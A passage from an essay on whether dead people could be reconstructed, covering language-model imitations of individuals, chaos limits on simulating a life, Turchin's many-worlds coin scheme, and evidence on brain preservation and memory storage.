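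They also found that most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation. It did much better on support for policies than on other subjects, which fits the results of Park and colleagues, whose simulations did well on social attitudes and badly on games. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality tests, where models that had read a person's writing mostly gave answers close to those of people in general.

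In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used more than 72,000 private messages, sent over ten years by one volunteer, to build several imitations of them with a small language model. Strangers often preferred the imitations' replies to the volunteer's own, but seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) reports a better imitation, also based on ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with him and his imitation at the same time, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That is too few rounds to distinguish guessing from being right 80% of the time. Everyone had to discuss an invented problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned questions about shared memories, such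 as past birthday presents, which would have made the game too easy.

Those questions matter most for reconstruction. An imitation can learn someone's way of writing from a sample, because the same habits appear in thousands of messages. A general picture of someone also needs little data. In the study by Park and colleagues, removing 80% of each interview reduced predictive accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a record of someone's particular experiences needs data about each one, and a given birthday present may appear in one message or none.

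### Running a life again

Cannell's and Turchin's simulations might seem to solve this problem, because they would generate a person's experiences as well as their character. Turchin suggests that if a simulation starts from a dead person's DNA, reproduces the conditions they lived in and is corrected when it departs from known facts, the mind that develops will be very close to the original.

In 2017, David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf studied Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning. They separated genetically identical fish at birth and raised them alone in conditions as similar as they could make them. The fish still developed lasting differences in behaviour. A simulation of a dead person's development would therefore need to include differences as small as those the researchers could not control, and nobody recorded such differences for people in the past.

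Chaos can magnify small differences in a nervous system. In the 1980s, Kazuyuki Aihara, Gen Matsumoto and colleagues showed that even a single nerve fibre from a squid can respond chaotically to a regular electrical stimulus. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 1996 that model networks become chaotic when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, as they seem to in the brain's outer layer.

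In 2010, Michael London and colleagues made a single nerve cell in a living rat's brain fire one extra time and estimated that this caused about 28 extra firings among the cells it connects to. If each of those firings caused another 28, and so on, the disturbance would reach millions of cells in five steps. The brain must somehow keep its overall activity under control, but the exact pattern of firing soon changes. London and colleagues concluded that the brain probably relies mainly on average firing rates, because exact timings are too unreliable.

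Chaos in the firing of individual neurons doesn't make everything about a person unpredictable. People keep their memories and most of their opinions from one week to the next. Chaos matters more for what comes to mind at a particular moment, and some of those moments have lasting effects. Turchin gives the example of someone who has to decide, after a night of toothache, whether to pay for an implant. He thinks simulating the whole night would make the decision easy to predict. But if the person was almost evenly torn, the simulation could produce either decision, depending on details that no evidence preserves.

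Cannell answers the objection from chaos by arguing that simulating the past is easier than forecasting, because we already know something about what happened. This is true of weather reanalysis, because stations measured the atmosphere every few hours. But nobody measured the brain cells of people in the past, so we have only their words and actions, which reveal far too little. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf calculated in 2010 that chaotic model networks can generate up to about one new bit of uncertainty each time a cell fires. If the brain's 86 billion nerve cells behaved like this and each fired once every ten seconds, they would generate nearly nine billion bits of uncertainty per second, while the person's behaviour would reveal about ten bits per second.

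Most of those bits probably never affect anything the person would care about. A superintelligence could find out which details the evidence determines by running the simulation many times with different random disturbances and keeping only the runs that fit the evidence. If the woman marries the same man in every remaining run, the evidence probably determines whom she married, but if she sees a fox in some runs and a hare in others, it doesn't determine which animal she saw. A single run would show one of the two in perfect detail, with no sign that this part was invented.

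Cannell also points out that specifying a mind takes very little data compared with specifying the Earth. This makes the computation easier, but the simulation still needs some evidence about each part of the mind it is supposed to recover.

### Creating every possible mind

Turchin calls the shortage of evidence the "lost information problem". He writes that we will never know whether the Russian tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father. But a simulation that has to include Alexander's memories must contain one answer or the other.

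Creating every possible mind would avoid the need to choose one. If many-worlds quantum mechanics is correct, every possible brain scan appears in Almond's random file in some branch of the quantum state, including the lost person's. But the technician in each branch sees only one file, which is almost certainly meaningless. Tipler's superintelligence would have all the minds in one place, but it would need enormous amounts of energy, which he expected to come from the universe's final collapse. The universe's accelerating expansion makes such a collapse less likely. Having every possible mind also would not reveal which one lived, just as the list of all possible die rolls does not reveal which roll occurred.

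Turchin illustrates the problem with a man called Bob, who wants to bring back his friend John Smith. In this simplified example, only the name matters. Bob remembers "John S." but not whether the surname was Smith or Simpson.

| How Bob chooses the name | Chance of "John Smith" | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | less than $10^{-30}$ | at least 100 |
| Random human names | about $10^{-10}$ | 33 |
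| Random choice between Smith and Simpson | 1 in 2 | 1 |

Each improvement comes from what Bob knows about human names or about his friend. The random device only makes the last choice and doesn't help identify John, though it produces John Simpson in half the branches.

Turchin's solution relies on other universes. If every possible history happens somewhere, there is another Bob with exactly the same memories whose dead friend really was John Simpson, not John Smith. Each Bob tosses a quantum coin to decide which man to create. When the first Bob creates Simpson, he has recreated the other Bob's friend, and the other Bob does the same for him by creating Smith. Across both universes, the amount of John Smith created equals the amount that died. The two Bobs can't communicate, so each has to rely on the other to reason in the same way.

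The scheme depends on the existence of such universes, and Turchin acknowledges that some Bobs might not take part. It also requires that a copy with no causal connection to the original still counts as that person. One commenter on Cannell's essay doubted that a coincidental match would continue anyone's consciousness, and Cannell replied that two identical files have no "history tags" to distinguish them.

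Even if all these assumptions are correct, the coin must have the right odds. Suppose that among all the Bobs with these memories, 90% had a friend called Smith and 10% had one called Simpson. If they all toss a fair coin, they will create five Smiths and five Simpsons for every nine Smiths and one Simpson who died. To match the original proportions, the coin must land on Smith 90% of the time. For whole minds, the random device would have to produce every combination of memories as often as it occurred among real people who left the same traces, so a superintelligence would first need a perfectly calibrated posterior.

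With a coin that picks Smith 90% of the time, each Bob gets his own friend back 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). If every Bob chose Smith instead, each would succeed 90% of the time, but nobody would ever recreate the Simpsons. Turchin's scheme therefore shares out resurrections fairly but lowers each Bob's chance of getting his own friend back. The coin gives Bob no information about the past, so after it has landed and he has recreated a John, the probability that his friend was called Smith is still 90%.

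Turchin himself recommends that people keep collecting data about their lives, because the theory behind the scheme might be wrong.

### Preserved brains

A preserved brain might still hold private memories, so nobody would have to infer them from other traces. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), a robot surgeon copies a living brain layer by layer, checking that each simulated layer produces the same signals as the tissue it replaces. A dead brain produces no signals to compare, but its structure may survive.

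The computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested in 1992 that a person is truly dead only when nobody could ever recover the information that made up their personality. This idea is known as information-theoretic death. According to Turchin and Chernyakov, its advantage is that it depends on what remains in the brain, whereas ordinary definitions of death change as medicine learns to revive people after longer intervals.

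If the laws of physics are reversible, cremation destroys no information, so this definition of death, taken literally, implies that nobody has ever died. The definition becomes useful if it refers only to information that someone could actually collect. A cremated brain is then like the burnt letter, while a well-preserved one may be more like a letter in a language that nobody can read yet.

There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and that these patients keep their memories and personalities. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Very recent memories may be more fragile, because they probably depend on ongoing brain activity.

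Experiments with preservation itself are less advanced. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which worms with about 300 nerve cells still showed learned behaviour after being stored at very low temperatures and revived. One of the review's authors did the experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of patterns of connections and the strengths of synapses. The survey also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which uses chemicals to fix the brain's molecules in place before cooling it, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories.

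The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may have held a middling view. Specialists in memory storage gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the other neuroscientists, although this difference could be due to chance. The median probability that someone could in theory create a working emulation of the whole brain was 40%. It rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of the person's brain cells during life.

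The disagreement is largely about what a scan would have to show. Cooling mature nerve cells from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, makes the tiny spines that carry many synapses disappear. The spines return in the same places when the cells warm up, so something other than the visible spines must record their positions. Most respondents thought that reading a memory would require identifying individual molecules in at least some places.

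Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted took part in the survey, and one of its authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation. A more important limitation is that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly. In practice, blood usually stops flowing some time before preservation can start, and cells and synapses begin to break down. If enough fragments stay in place, a superintelligence might work out how they fitted together, as researchers did with the sheets of the Herculaneum scrolls, but it would have to guess wherever different original connections could have left the same damage.

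Even a perfect scan would show the brain only as it was when preservation began, whereas Moravec expected to reconstruct people at any stage of their lives. If the woman who saw the fox still remembered it when she died, her brain, if preserved, might contain the memory even though she never told anyone. If she had forgotten it by then and no trace remained in her brain, the scan would reveal no more about that walk than her letters do.
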